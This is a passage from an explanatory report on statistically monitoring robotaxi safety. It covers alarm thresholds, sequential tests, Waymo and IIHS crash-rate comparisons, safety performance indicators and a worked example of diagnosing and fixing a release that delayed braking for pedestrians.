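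Bringing that upper limit down to the budget takes four years, or 300 million km, without a contact. The fleet will probably manage that only if it is much safer than required. A fleet exactly on budget has a 5% chance of driving that far without a contact. At half the budget the chance is 22%, and at a tenth it is 74%. If one contact happens, the distance needed rises to about 470 million km.

The formula also assumes that events are independent. A power cut or a bad map update could cause three contacts in one evening, and the count of three would then reflect one fault. The operator should record the contacts as linked but still count all three in the crash total, because three people were hit.

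### Twenty late brakings a day

The fleet's late-braking budget is 20 events a day. Suppose an alarm sounds when the daily count reaches 30. If the true rate is 20 a day, the Poisson distribution gives a 2% chance of an alarm on any day. If the rate doubles to 40, the chance is about 95%, so the operator would probably learn of the doubling by the next morning.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that Waymo tracked improvement using the rates of its two mildest classes of collision. These collisions were frequent enough to detect moderate to large differences in their rates over 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board. Detecting such differences for severe collisions would have required many more miles.

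However, late brakings vary more than the simple formula allows for. If rain raises the expected number to 30, the alarm will sound on about half of wet days. The operator can set separate thresholds for wet and dry roads, as long as together they stay within the overall budget.

It also needs an alarm for each depot, where the budget is four late brakings a day. An alarm set at nine sounds falsely on about 2% of days, the same as the fleet alarm, but because the counts are smaller, it sounds on only 41% of days when the rate doubles. The depot with dirty lenses averages 11 late brakings a day, which would set off the alarm on 77% of days and give a 95% chance of detecting the problem within two days. The annual audit could easily miss the same problem.

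### Repeated looks

A 2% chance of a false alarm is low for one day, but the operator checks every day, so it should expect about eight false alarms a year from the fleet indicator alone. The five depot alarms add another roughly every ten days. If staff spend a morning investigating each one and find nothing, they may stop taking the alarms seriously.

One remedy is to count over a longer period. The fleet's weekly budget is 140 late brakings. An alarm threshold of 165 gives a false alarm in about 2% of weeks and catches a 25% rise in the rate in nearly 80% of weeks. Daily checks against the old threshold of 30 would catch the same rise about as often over a week, but would give at least one false alarm in 14% of weeks. A sudden doubling may go unnoticed for days in the weekly count, so it makes sense to run both, with the daily threshold raised above 30.

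Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm when events are rare. For a fleet that stays exactly on budget, the threshold of three contacts in a year gives a false alarm in 4% of years, but the chance of at least one over ten years is 32%. A similar problem arises when analysts keep testing one growing set of data. If they run an ordinary test with a 5% error rate at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

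A sequential test is designed for repeated looks at the data. In the best-known version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, engineers choose two rates to distinguish and keep a running score. To compare the budget with twice the budget, they add 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for each contact and subtract 1 for every 100 million km. They conclude that the rate is too high if the score reaches +2.94, and that the fleet is on budget if it falls to −2.94. With these limits, each kind of error has a probability of about 5%, however often they check the score.

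The test can use only the data the fleet has collected. If the contact rate were double the budget of one per 100 million km, the score would take nine or ten years on average to reach a limit. For late braking, with a budget of one event per 10,000 km, the same test would take eight or nine hours.

For monitoring with no end date, engineers often reset the score to zero whenever it goes negative. This version, known as CUSUM, prevents a long good record from delaying detection of a new fault. It will eventually give a false alarm, so engineers set its limit according to how many years they want between false alarms.

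People can also distort a result by choosing when to report it. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a 2026 paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, warns that more data make this easier, because an analyst can try many comparisons and publish one when it becomes statistically significant. It recommends that, before there is a result to report, analysts publish the benchmarks, the outcomes they will measure and the number of miles they expect to need. It also recommends fixing the reporting period before the analysis.

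### What a new release does to old evidence

The 300 million km calculation assumes that the same system drives all of them. The operator releases 26 versions a year, so each drives about 2.8 million km, and a version that exactly meets the budget would have an expected 0.028 contacts. Even a version ten times as dangerous as the budget allows would have a 76% chance of finishing its two weeks without a contact. The operator could therefore never show that any single version was safe using this indicator alone.

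Most releases change only part of the system, so earlier kilometres remain partly relevant. Scanlon and colleagues describe a proposal to use the whole record but give more weight to recent driving. Suppose the engineers value each version's kilometres at 90% of the next version's. The weighted record then never exceeds 28 million km, however long the fleet drives, and even with no contacts the upper limit on the rate stays at about 11 per 100 million km. With a weight of 99%, the record can grow to 280 million km, which with no contacts is nearly enough to show that the rate is within budget. The weight therefore largely determines the conclusion, and it should depend on what changed. A new pedestrian detector justifies a much lower weight than a new door chime.

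This problem is smaller for frequent events. A version's budget over two weeks is 280 late brakings, and an alarm set at 315 has a false alarm rate of about 2% and catches a 20% rise nearly nine times in ten. This is the strongest practical reason to have leading indicators, as long as the operator can defend the link between late braking and contacts.

Scanlon and colleagues compare several reporting periods. Results for one version are the most relevant but may never include enough miles. A rolling period, such as the last 50 million miles, tracks recent performance but mixes a few versions. The all-time record gives the most statistical power but responds more slowly to changes as it grows.

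### Crash rates against human drivers

The main published lagging indicator for driverless cars is the all-time crash rate compared with a human benchmark. Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its vehicles had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77, and 0.29 crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, against 1.61. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, which works out at three where average human drivers would have had about 58.

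Most of these rates count crashed vehicles, not crashes, and people often confuse the two. Waymo gives the example of 2022, when American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. The national rate was therefore 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet's rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so comparing it with 1.9 would make a fleet of average drivers look about 75% worse than average.

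*Building Scientific Consensus* also explains why nearly all the evidence concerns Waymo. American companies must report crashes to the federal government but not how far their vehicles have driven, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without the distance. According to Scanlon and colleagues, only Waymo has voluntarily published both crashes and mileage in enough detail.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison of driverless vehicles with human drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The researchers read each driverless crash report and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles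 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

The table shows this alongside Waymo's own results. One of the analyses included, *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), adjusts for the time of day. The intervals marked with an asterisk were calculated from the crash counts using a Poisson model, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
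|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99%* |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Airbag in any vehicle | 82% | 77–85%* |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% | 79–85%* |
| Scanlon and colleagues (time of day) | 127 million | Serious injury or death | 90% | 78–100% |
| Scanlon and colleagues (time of day) | 127 million | Airbag in any vehicle | 86% | 80–93% |
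| Scanlon and colleagues (time of day) | 127 million | Any injury | 82% | 77–88% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Reportable to police | 68% | 59–75%* |

Waymo's methods come from peer-reviewed papers. The most detailed, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes (interval 87–99%) and 91% fewer airbag crashes (76–98%). No crash type was significantly more frequent than in human driving.

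The width of these intervals depends mostly on how many crashes the smaller fleet has had. It hardly matters that Waymo's miles are a tiny fraction of the trillions that Americans drive each year. In the IIHS study, for example, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag reports that the city contributed only about 555,000 miles. At the study's average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one more or one fewer would have changed the result greatly.

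### Which human drivers?

The average driver is a low standard for a machine that never drinks or looks at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) covered the IIHS study under a headline that called the human bar "way too low". Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that a benchmark for sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, which nobody does. The comparison with average drivers answers a question about public health, but it doesn't establish that the vehicles are as safe as they should be. Waymo itself says that its safety case, not this comparison, has to show that.

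Some studies use stricter benchmarks. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared its insurance claims with those of human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. These reductions were only slightly smaller than those against all cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as its benchmark, whose work is closer to a robotaxi's. But Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to the state regulator in that period.

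Location matters at least as much as the choice of driver. Waymo's injury crash rate is only about a fifth lower in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, but its reported reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles because the human benchmark is 2.7 times as high in San Francisco. For all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, the IIHS found a reduction of only 35%. Streetsblog USA suggests that this may reflect inconsistent reporting to police there.

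Crash rates also depend on the time of day. Scanlon and colleagues found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the overall average. People who drove where and when Waymo's vehicles do would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population, depending on the outcome, so ignoring the time of day understates Waymo's advantage. Adjusting for it makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes the human standard less demanding, since drunk and tired drivers are probably part of the reason that nights are dangerous.

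### Crashes that nobody reports

Companies have to report even minor driverless crashes, while many human drivers never call the police. Waymo uses an NHTSA estimate that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, and raises its human injury benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The estimate is national, and Waymo accepts that the true figure may differ between cities. Waymo does not adjust its airbag and serious-injury benchmarks this way, so the results based on them are more convincing.

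The IIHS removed driverless crashes that a person would not have reported, which left only 22% of the 736 it considered. Someone has to judge each report, and Teoh and colleagues say that reading them by hand cannot continue as fleets grow. Jang used a language model instead. It identified the type of crash correctly 74% of the time, and its output tended to follow the operator's account. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points indicated that the driverless vehicle had hit the other one, but the model's output matched this in only seven.

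Some outcomes that seem objective are also unreliable. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, against 159 in which the other vehicle was, probably because operators tow any car that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. Using towing as a sign of severity would therefore overstate how bad driverless crashes are.

Empty vehicles bias the comparison in the other direction. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a car with nobody on board to injure. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied vehicles raises the driverless figure to 44%, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside its vehicles and that airbags deploy even in empty cars. Its reduction in airbag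 deployments is as large as its reduction in injuries, which suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of its lower injury rate per mile.

### Who did the counting?

Waymo's staff wrote most of these studies, and the company benefits from good results. It has published its crash list, mileage and benchmarks so that others can repeat the calculations. The IIHS study supports the general conclusion with a different method, but the IIHS had to get its driverless mileage from Waymo. Researchers also depend on crash descriptions written by the operators. Jang found that these descriptions did not mention an airbag deployment in at least 20 of the 112 crashes where the report form recorded one.

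Jang's comparison of crash types avoids the mileage problem because it measures what share of crashes are of each type. It can include every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes more or less often than people do. For rear-end crashes, Jang also uses the number of times a vehicle is hit from behind as a substitute for mileage. Driverless vehicles struck another vehicle from behind in about 12 severe crashes for every 100 in which they were struck, while for human drivers the numbers are equal. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that this method suits driverless cars, since the cars' driving style may change how often others run into them. In this case, the mileage-based IIHS figures imply a ratio of about 15 per 100, which is reassuringly close to Jang's.

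### Deaths

Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate outcome, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. American roads had 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to *Building Scientific Consensus*. At that rate, there would be about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. This is a rough guide, because the national figure includes freeways and rural roads. Two deaths over that distance would be too few to tell whether a fleet was as dangerous as the average driver or half as dangerous.

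Waymo's evidence on deaths is therefore indirect. Its serious-injury category includes fatal crashes, and it has simulated how its system would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the simulation and on crashes that human drivers caused, so they provide little evidence about fatal mistakes that only an automated system would make.

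### Faults that an average hides

A fleet can have an excellent average safety record and still have a serious recurring fault. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes in its 271.3 million miles. If a single software fault had caused ten of them, fixing it would raise the reduction in injury crashes only from 82% to 83%, so monitoring that percentage would not reveal the fault.

Breaking the total down by crash type shows that the reduction is uneven. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404, and seven with pedestrians, where it predicts 93. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, 48% fewer than the 169 predicted, but these make up almost half of all its injury crashes. Other drivers may have caused most of them, as the IIHS results suggest, but an engineer should still check how many followed unnecessary braking.

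The all-time record also hides recent changes. Quartz (2026) puts Waymo's total to the end of March at over 220 million miles, so the fleet was adding roughly 17 million a month by the summer. If a new release doubled the injury crash rate for a month, the vehicles would have about 23 injury crashes instead of 11 or 12. Chance would produce a difference that large well under 1% of the time, but the all-time reduction would only fall from 82% to 81%.

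IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. An operator has better data than the public and does not have to wait for the federal reports. It can compare each month's crashes with its own recent rate, by type and by software version, and read every crash description.

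## Collecting violations, responding to them and revising the safety case

Comparing a count with a threshold takes seconds, but the operator needs equipment, staff and some decisions made in advance to produce a count that people can trust and to act on it. Suppose one of the operator's taxis brakes late for a pedestrian at nine in the evening.

### From one late braking to the fleet count

Software on the taxi calculates how hard the taxi had to brake for each pedestrian. If the braking exceeds a set threshold, the taxi saves a clip that might run from 30 seconds before the stop to 10 seconds after it. The clip contains the sensor recordings and the system's detections, predictions and commands. The taxi can save data from before the event because it records continuously, overwriting the oldest data.

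It makes sense to trigger the clip at a lower value than the SPI's threshold. The SPI counts braking as late from 4 m/s², but saving clips from 3.5 m/s² lets engineers later test a stricter threshold or check whether a calculation error is keeping events just below the current one.

The taxi sends a short record at once, with the time, place, speed, light, weather and required deceleration, and uploads the clip when it returns to the depot. The fleet count therefore rises within minutes, but reviewers can't see the clip until morning. Each taxi also sends a daily summary of how far it drove and how many crossings and pedestrians it encountered, even if it had no events. The operator needs these figures to calculate rates, and a missing summary reveals a broken recorder, which could otherwise be mistaken for a day without events.

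Then someone has to classify the event. Perren and colleagues recommend that the company remove false positives, split the data by conditions that affect risk and divide by exposure. A false positive might be a "pedestrian" that turns out to be a cardboard figure outside a shop. Unreviewed events should stay in the count, because otherwise a growing backlog would look like an improvement. Reviewers should not work for the team whose software they are judging, and it helps if they cannot see which version was driving. Software can do the first sorting, but people need to check a sample of its results.

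UL 4600 requires a record of the software version, but the operator should also record the map version, the sensor calibration and any temporary speed limits, because each can affect how late a taxi brakes. The operator then adds the event to the counts for the fleet, the depot and the release.

Counting violations is not always enough, because a count leaves out how long each one lasted. A taxi that follows a van too closely adds one event to the count whether it does so for two seconds or ten minutes. For measures like following distance, Perren and colleagues recommend also calculating the share of travel time spent beyond the threshold.

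### What the taxi does not record

All of this depends on what the taxi's software detects. If a taxi fails to detect a pedestrian and she jumps back onto the kerb, it doesn't stop, so it records no late braking and saves no clip. A fleet that counts only what its software detects will miss that software's worst failures. A release that detects fewer pedestrians could even lower the late-braking count.

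Perren and colleagues therefore want companies to use police reports, public reports and incident investigations as well. Remote assistants see where taxis have trouble, and riders feel swerves that no trigger was written to detect. Fire crews know when a taxi blocked them, and a city's transport agency knows when one held up a bus or when a contractor repainted a junction.

When a member of the public reports a traffic violation, the manufacturer can look up what the vehicle recorded at the time, but only if the recording still exists. If the taxis overwrite everything except clips after 24 hours, the manufacturer can't check a complaint that arrives on the third day unless a clip covers the incident. The operator could keep a compact log of positions, detections and commands for a month, which takes far less storage than video.

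Several sources may report the same event but give different times or locations for it. Perren and colleagues warn that if each manufacturer resolves such conflicts in its own way, the manufacturers' figures will be harder to compare. Even "rain" needs a common definition, because a vehicle may measure visibility, a weather station measures rainfall in millimetres, and a passer-by says only that it was raining.

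Outside reports are too patchy to give a reliable rate, since people mostly report what frightened or annoyed them. They are more useful for finding events that the triggers miss. If a rider's report matches no clip, engineers can work out why, write a new trigger and run it over the month of stored logs to see how often the same thing happened.

### BMW's review of minimal risk manoeuvres

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. BMW's framework for the system, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, gives three reasons to monitor cars after release. Developers may have overlooked a hazardous scenario, real conditions may differ from their assumptions, and the mix of scenarios may shift, possibly because of the automated cars themselves.

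In the framework's example, a dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet. If these manoeuvres cluster unexpectedly in a region or on a stretch of road, and the cluster meets pre-set criteria, BMW must immediately shut the system down there.

Fallback manoeuvres are a good place to start because they are easy to identify, and a car that stops in a motorway lane is itself a hazard. A cluster of them might point to new roadworks or faded lane markings. The invented fleet has about 20 fallbacks a day, so a reviewer who spent 15 minutes on each could examine them all in five hours.

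The method suits BMW better than it would suit a taxi operator. A Level 3 car has a driver who can drive through an area where the system is off, whereas a driverless taxi service has to stop serving that area and get its vehicles out. The review also misses any case where the car carried on because it had not detected a problem. The paper describing the framework reports that all parameters are within expected norms, but it gives no counts that an outsider could check.

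### The argument for relying on indicators

A company that relies on SPIs is making an argument that could be wrong. Ratiu and colleagues write out this argument as a safety case, with the top claim that the company's safety management system uses SPIs to keep the product's safety case valid throughout the product's life.

One branch of the argument is that the company has defined its SPIs systematically. Lagging indicators must cover every incident, loss and near miss of the whole vehicle, and leading indicators must give people enough warning to react. Another branch is that the company collects violations reliably and analyses them in time, with a root cause analysis for each. The last is that it responds adequately, by changing the safety case and its indicators, the vehicles, or the way it operates the fleet.

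Ratiu and colleagues then list eleven "challenge claims" that would undermine their own argument if true. To test these claims, they propose eight meta-SPIs, which are indicators of whether the SPIs work as intended.

| Challenge | Meta-SPI that would support it |
|---|---|
| No set of SPIs can detect enough of the ways a safety case fails | A loss occurs, but no lower-level SPI was violated |
| SPIs miss violations of their claims, predict too little or leave parts of the safety case uncovered | A higher-level SPI is violated, but no lower-level one |
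| Staff may not have time to respond before a loss | The same SPI is violated again before staff finish analysing the last violation |
| Staff may not find the cause | An investigation ends without a conclusive cause |
| Correlations and other data may not reveal what has changed | Violations continue, and neither source explains them |
| The response may be late or ineffective | The same SPI is violated again after the response |
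| Revised SPIs may be no better | Higher-level violations still come as a surprise |
| Restrictions may not be enough | Violations continue while a restriction is in force |

Suppose a taxi hits a man carrying an umbrella at dusk, while the indicators for late braking, sensor misses and lens cleaning are all within their thresholds. The crash is evidence of both a fault in the vehicle and a gap in the indicators. The operator has to fix the fault and add an indicator that could have revealed it earlier.

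The sixth row covers whether the retraining worked, which the auditor in the lens-cleaning example did not check before she closed her finding. If more than five in 1,000 taxis leave that depot with an uncleaned lens the following month, the meta-SPI shows that the retraining did not work.

The first two meta-SPIs are also lagging indicators, since both detect a problem only after something has gone wrong at a higher level. The first will also have little data if the operator applies it only to serious crashes. The operator could instead apply it to the fleet's 60 minor and major contacts a year and count how many had no related lower-level violation beforehand. If 45 of the 60 had none, the lower-level SPIs would be giving no early warning of most contacts.

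Ratiu and colleagues describe the meta-SPIs as a starting point that they had not yet validated, and they give no thresholds for them. An operator would have to set its own, because counts fluctuate and a higher-level SPI will sometimes cross its threshold by chance when no lower-level SPI has crossed its own.

### Choosing a response

Ratiu and colleagues describe restrictions that range from lowering speeds to closing off areas to grounding the fleet. The operator's full set of responses might look like this.

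| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | The count is high but below the alarm | 26 late brakings on a wet day |
| Investigate | An alarm has sounded, but the added risk is small | One depot records nine late brakings |
| Lower the speed | More stopping distance would reduce the risk, whatever the cause | A lower limit near crossings |
| Restrict the ODD | The fault occurs in places or conditions the operator can avoid | No service at a repainted junction |
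| Change the software | Engineers know the cause and have tested a fix, or can return to an earlier version | A corrected prediction model |
| Ground the fleet | Serious harm is likely, and the operator cannot avoid the conditions | Taxis often fail to detect people in wheelchairs |

An operator can combine these responses. It should usually investigate while a restriction is in force, and a software change may allow it to lift the restriction. Some violations also need a different response. If dirty lenses caused the violation, for example, the depot has to clean them more often.

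The choice depends mainly on how severe the harm could be, how much the risk has risen and how much driving the problem affects. A fault that adds 20 late brakings a day to a fleet of 1,000 taxis would add one every five days to a fleet of ten. The small operator can reasonably investigate for a week before restricting anything, but the large one would have 140 more late brakings in that time.

Restrictions can also create risks or make the service useless. In a worked example from BMW's framework, another car cuts in from the next lane, and the estimated injury risk from this scenario alone is about ten times the budget for all scenarios. The engineers reject removing the delay before the automated car acts on a detection, because that would cause more false braking. They also reject a lower general speed limit, because it would make the system unavailable too often. Instead, they limit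 how much faster the automated car may travel than the traffic beside it, since the other cars cut in when the next lane is congested.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest a "minimum evidence window", under which the company acts only if a drop in confidence lasts for a set time or number of observations. This prevents a speed limit from changing back and forth with every noisy count. It would be a bad rule for crashes that injure someone, because one such crash can justify a restriction the same evening.

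### A release doubles late braking

The operator installs release 14 on all 1,000 taxis on Monday night. The fleet normally brakes late about 20 times a day, 12 times in daylight and 8 after dark. On Tuesday the count reaches 30 by 9 p.m. and an alarm sounds. By midnight it is 41, with 12 in daylight and 29 after dark. Over the following days it averages about 40 a day whenever the taxis drive at their normal speeds.

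On the first evening, the duty safety manager has only the short records, but she can see that the excess began after sunset and affects all five depots, so dirty lenses at one depot are an unlikely cause. Going back to release 13 would reopen a security hole in the link to the remote assistants, which release 14 closed. At ten o'clock she instead limits the taxis to 40 km/h on the approach to crossings after dark. If the taxis respond within half a second, as the safety case assumes, they then need 21 m to stop on a wet road instead of 31 m, which gives some margin for a fault she does not yet understand.

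She keeps the fleet in service. Under the operator's budget, at most one late braking in 20,000 may end in contact with the pedestrian. If that ratio still holds, 20 more late brakings a day would add one contact in about 1,000 days. The new late brakings could be more dangerous, but even at ten times the risk they would add one contact in about 100 days. She can reasonably take a few days to find the cause, as long as the speed limit is working.

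Engineers first run the event-counting software from both releases on the same recordings. The counts match, so the taxis really are braking later. Reviewers then watch the clips and find that the taxis still detect pedestrians from at least 35 m. But in most of the after-dark events, the taxis start braking about 0.9 seconds after first detecting the pedestrian, instead of 0.5.

The engineers replay the clips, removing a different release 14 change each time. The delay disappears when they remove a rule meant to stop taxis from braking for cracks in the road. The rule requires the software to detect a pedestrian in five consecutive frames before the taxi brakes. At ten frames a second, the fifth detection comes 0.4 seconds after the first, and the brakes act 0.1 seconds later. But after dark, the detector sometimes misses the pedestrian in a frame, and the count starts again. If this happens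 in the fourth frame, the fifth consecutive detection comes in the ninth, and the taxi starts to brake 0.9 seconds after the first detection.

At 50 km/h the taxi covers 12.5 m in that time. It then needs 24.1 m to stop on a wet road, for a total of 36.6 m. A taxi that detects a pedestrian at 35 m, exactly as its safety case requires, would stop 1.6 m inside the crossing. The claim that it brakes in time is false, even though the claim about detection is still true.

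At 40 km/h the same delay gives a stopping distance of 25.4 m, so the temporary limit was low enough. Under the limit, the count falls to 15 a day, which is better than before release 14 but is not evidence that the software is safe at 50 km/h.

The engineers change the rule to five detections in any six frames. One missed frame now delays braking by only 0.1 seconds, to 0.6 seconds after the first detection. The stopping distance at 50 km/h is now 32.4 m, which is less than 35 m but still more than the original 31 m. When the engineers run the fixed version on older recordings, it brakes late 25 times a day, against a budget of 20. So they also lower the speed limit near crossings to 48 km/h after dark, which cuts the stopping distance to 30.2 m.

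In the replays, the fixed version responds faster to pedestrians. The engineers also replay the recordings of cracked roads to check that the taxis have not gone back to braking for the cracks. Then they repeat the track tests with the moving dummy and also run them after dark, which nobody had done for the original safety case.

Next, one depot runs the fixed version for five nights at the new limit of 48 km/h. Its taxis stop for pedestrians 10,000 times after dark, and in four of those stops braking starts more than 0.6 seconds after the first detection. Under release 14, there would have been about 600 such stops. The depot also records seven late brakings after dark, compared with the eight expected at the old rate. Seven is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the response times are strong evidence that the engineers have fixed the fault. The operator installs the version at the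 other depots and keeps comparing late braking with the old rate.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes recalibrating an indicator's assumptions or threshold from changing the structure of the argument. The safety case here needs both changes, because the half-second response was an assumption inside a calculation and had no claim or indicator of its own.

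| Part of the safety case | Before release 14 | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: the taxi yields to pedestrians at crossings | Holds at up to 50 km/h | Holds at up to 50 km/h by day and 48 km/h after dark |
| Claim: it detects pedestrians from at least 35 m | Recordings by day and night | Unchanged |
| Claim: it brakes in time | Track tests on dry and wet surfaces | The same tests, plus tests after dark |
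| Response time | Assumed to be 0.5 s | A new claim: at most 0.5 s by day and 0.6 s after dark |
| Stopping distance on a wet road | 31 m | 31 m by day, 30 m after dark |
| Late-braking SPI | 1 per 10,000 km | Same threshold, plus a separate alarm after dark |
| Slow-response SPI | None | 1 per 1,000 stops for pedestrians |

Loba and colleagues describe a third kind of update, to the template a company uses to build its arguments. If the operator used the same template for its arguments about cyclists and about cars pulling out, those arguments probably contain the same untested half-second figure. The engineers should correct them too, without waiting for another alarm.

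Loba and colleagues write that a deployed vehicle should never have an invalid safety argument. The operator's argument was invalid on Tuesday evening, before anyone knew. The 40 km/h limit made the braking claim true again, but only under that limit. The operator should have written the limit into the safety case the next day instead of waiting for the fix.

The operator could also have started the rollout at one depot. Favarò and colleagues describe phased rollouts at Waymo, with extra monitoring at the start. One depot takes five days to drive as far as the whole fleet drives in one, so the operator would have needed about five days to detect the problem, and a similar number of late brakings would have happened by then. But only 200 taxis would have had the fault during the investigation, and the operator could have compared them with taxis at the other four depots in the same weather.

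### Who may stop the fleet

The duty manager could act at ten in the evening because the operator had given her written authority and engineers had already tested the speed setting she used. If she had needed the head of operations to consent, the decision would have rested with someone who is also responsible for the number of trips.

Waymo's committees are suited to approving planned releases, but urgent problems cannot wait for them to meet. Favarò and colleagues describe a separate field safety programme that evaluates whether new problems need immediate action, which can include partly or completely suspending the service.

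BMW sets criteria in advance for closing an area, so the decision depends less on one person's courage. If a rule closes a road after three unexplained stops there, nobody has to defend the decision to an angry manager. But rules can't cover every problem, so the operator also needs someone on duty who can act on judgement. A sensible arrangement lets that person restrict or stop the service alone but requires a wider group, including the head of safety, to restart it.

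Stopping the fleet has its own dangers, because 1,000 taxis stopped where they were would block junctions, strand riders and get in the way of ambulances. Except in an extreme emergency, grounding the fleet should mean that taxis accept no new trips, finish their current ones if that is safe and return to their depots. The operator should rehearse this procedure at a quiet hour to check that it works.

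### Raising a threshold to silence an alarm

With the first version of the fix, the fleet would have braked late 25 times a day, against a budget of 20. Someone could have proposed raising the budget to 25 instead of lowering the speed limit, arguing that the fix had removed most of the problem and 25 was close enough.

The operator can test this proposal with the ratio in its safety case. At 25 late brakings a day, the fleet would have 12,500 in 100 million km. It would stay within the same limit on contacts only if at most one late braking in 25,000 ended in a contact, instead of one in 20,000. The engineers would have to show that late brakings had become less dangerous, and a slower response gives no reason to think so.

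Loba and colleagues expect some violations early in commercial service to require new assumptions or thresholds but no change to the structure of the argument. In their example, an automated truck must not drive in heavy snow, and an indicator tracks how often it fails to recognise such snow. A violation might mean that the threshold was poorly chosen, or that trucks are driving through snow they cannot handle. In the second case, the company may have to restrict the ODD further or change the sensors.

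The operator can separate these cases by finishing the investigation before anyone discusses the threshold. A proposal to raise the threshold should include new evidence about harm, and someone other than the indicator's owner should approve it. Analysts should also recalculate earlier results with the new threshold, so that nobody mistakes a fall in violations caused by the change for better driving.

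Perren and colleagues consider whether manufacturers or regulators should set the thresholds. Manufacturers can fit them to their own ODDs, while thresholds set by the regulator would make companies easier to compare. They suggest that manufacturers could set the first thresholds and regulators could develop common ones as data accumulate. In either case, they want the regulator to see detailed evidence for each value. This would make it harder for a company to raise a threshold quietly, if it also had to justify later changes.

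### Keeping a safety case current

The operator releases software every two weeks. If its safety case has 600 claims and an engineer needs half a day to review each, a complete review takes 300 working days. If a release affects only 30 claims, the review takes 15 days, and two engineers can finish it before the next release. This shorter review works only if the team identifies the right 30 claims. The release 14 team had listed the five-frame rule under false braking, and nobody connected it with the half-second assumption.

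*Dynamic assurance* aims to keep this connection up to date. Denney and Pai use the term for continued, justified confidence that a system is operating at the level of risk its approval assumed. Their software tool, AdvoCATE, links indicators to the claims and assumptions they test, and shows in green or red whether each indicator's conditions are met. They also outline a formal consistency check that requires an indicator for every measurable quantity in the argument, and an explanation in the argument of what each indicator is for. This check would have flagged the half-second before release 14, because it was measurable but nobody was measuring it. In 2024 AdvoCATE's support for safety indicators was still preliminary.

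Herd and colleagues automate a different task, updating confidence in claims. A company could set their method to respond when disbelief in a claim passes a limit, either by alerting managers or by starting to collect data for retraining. The method also leaves a record that auditors can use to trace how the company handled each violation. But it adjusts confidence only in existing claims, so it could not have supplied the missing claim about response time. It also assumes that successive groups of observations are independent, which is unlikely when they come from one wet evening in the same city.

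*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses monitoring results to create new test scenarios and set their pass/fail criteria, much as the operator should now test every release on recordings made after dark. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) discusses continuous validation of deployed vehicles that receive over-the-air software updates, and refers to CERTAIN, a European project that is due to develop a working method by 2028.

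Waymo reduces the problem by basing its safety case on its methods and governance. According to Favarò and colleagues, the case supports the conclusion that these, if applied consistently, will keep each release acceptably safe. The argument can stay much the same from one release to the next, while the results for the twelve criteria change. A team separate from the people who own the methods writes the safety case, to reduce confirmation bias.

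This is practical, but it makes the safety case depend more on process, and a sound process can still produce a bad driver. The evidence about driving then has to come from the results for each release, so an outsider who reads only the stable part of the safety case learns little about the version on the road.

An operator that cannot keep up can also release less often. It could release changes to detection, prediction and braking once a quarter, after fully reviewing the claims they might affect, and keep the two-week schedule for door chimes and the booking screen. Urgent safety and security fixes would still need a faster route, and the operator should release them separately from other changes. If the security fix had not shared a release with the five-frame rule, the duty manager could have restored the old braking software on Tuesday night.

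## Two failures in service and what monitoring showed

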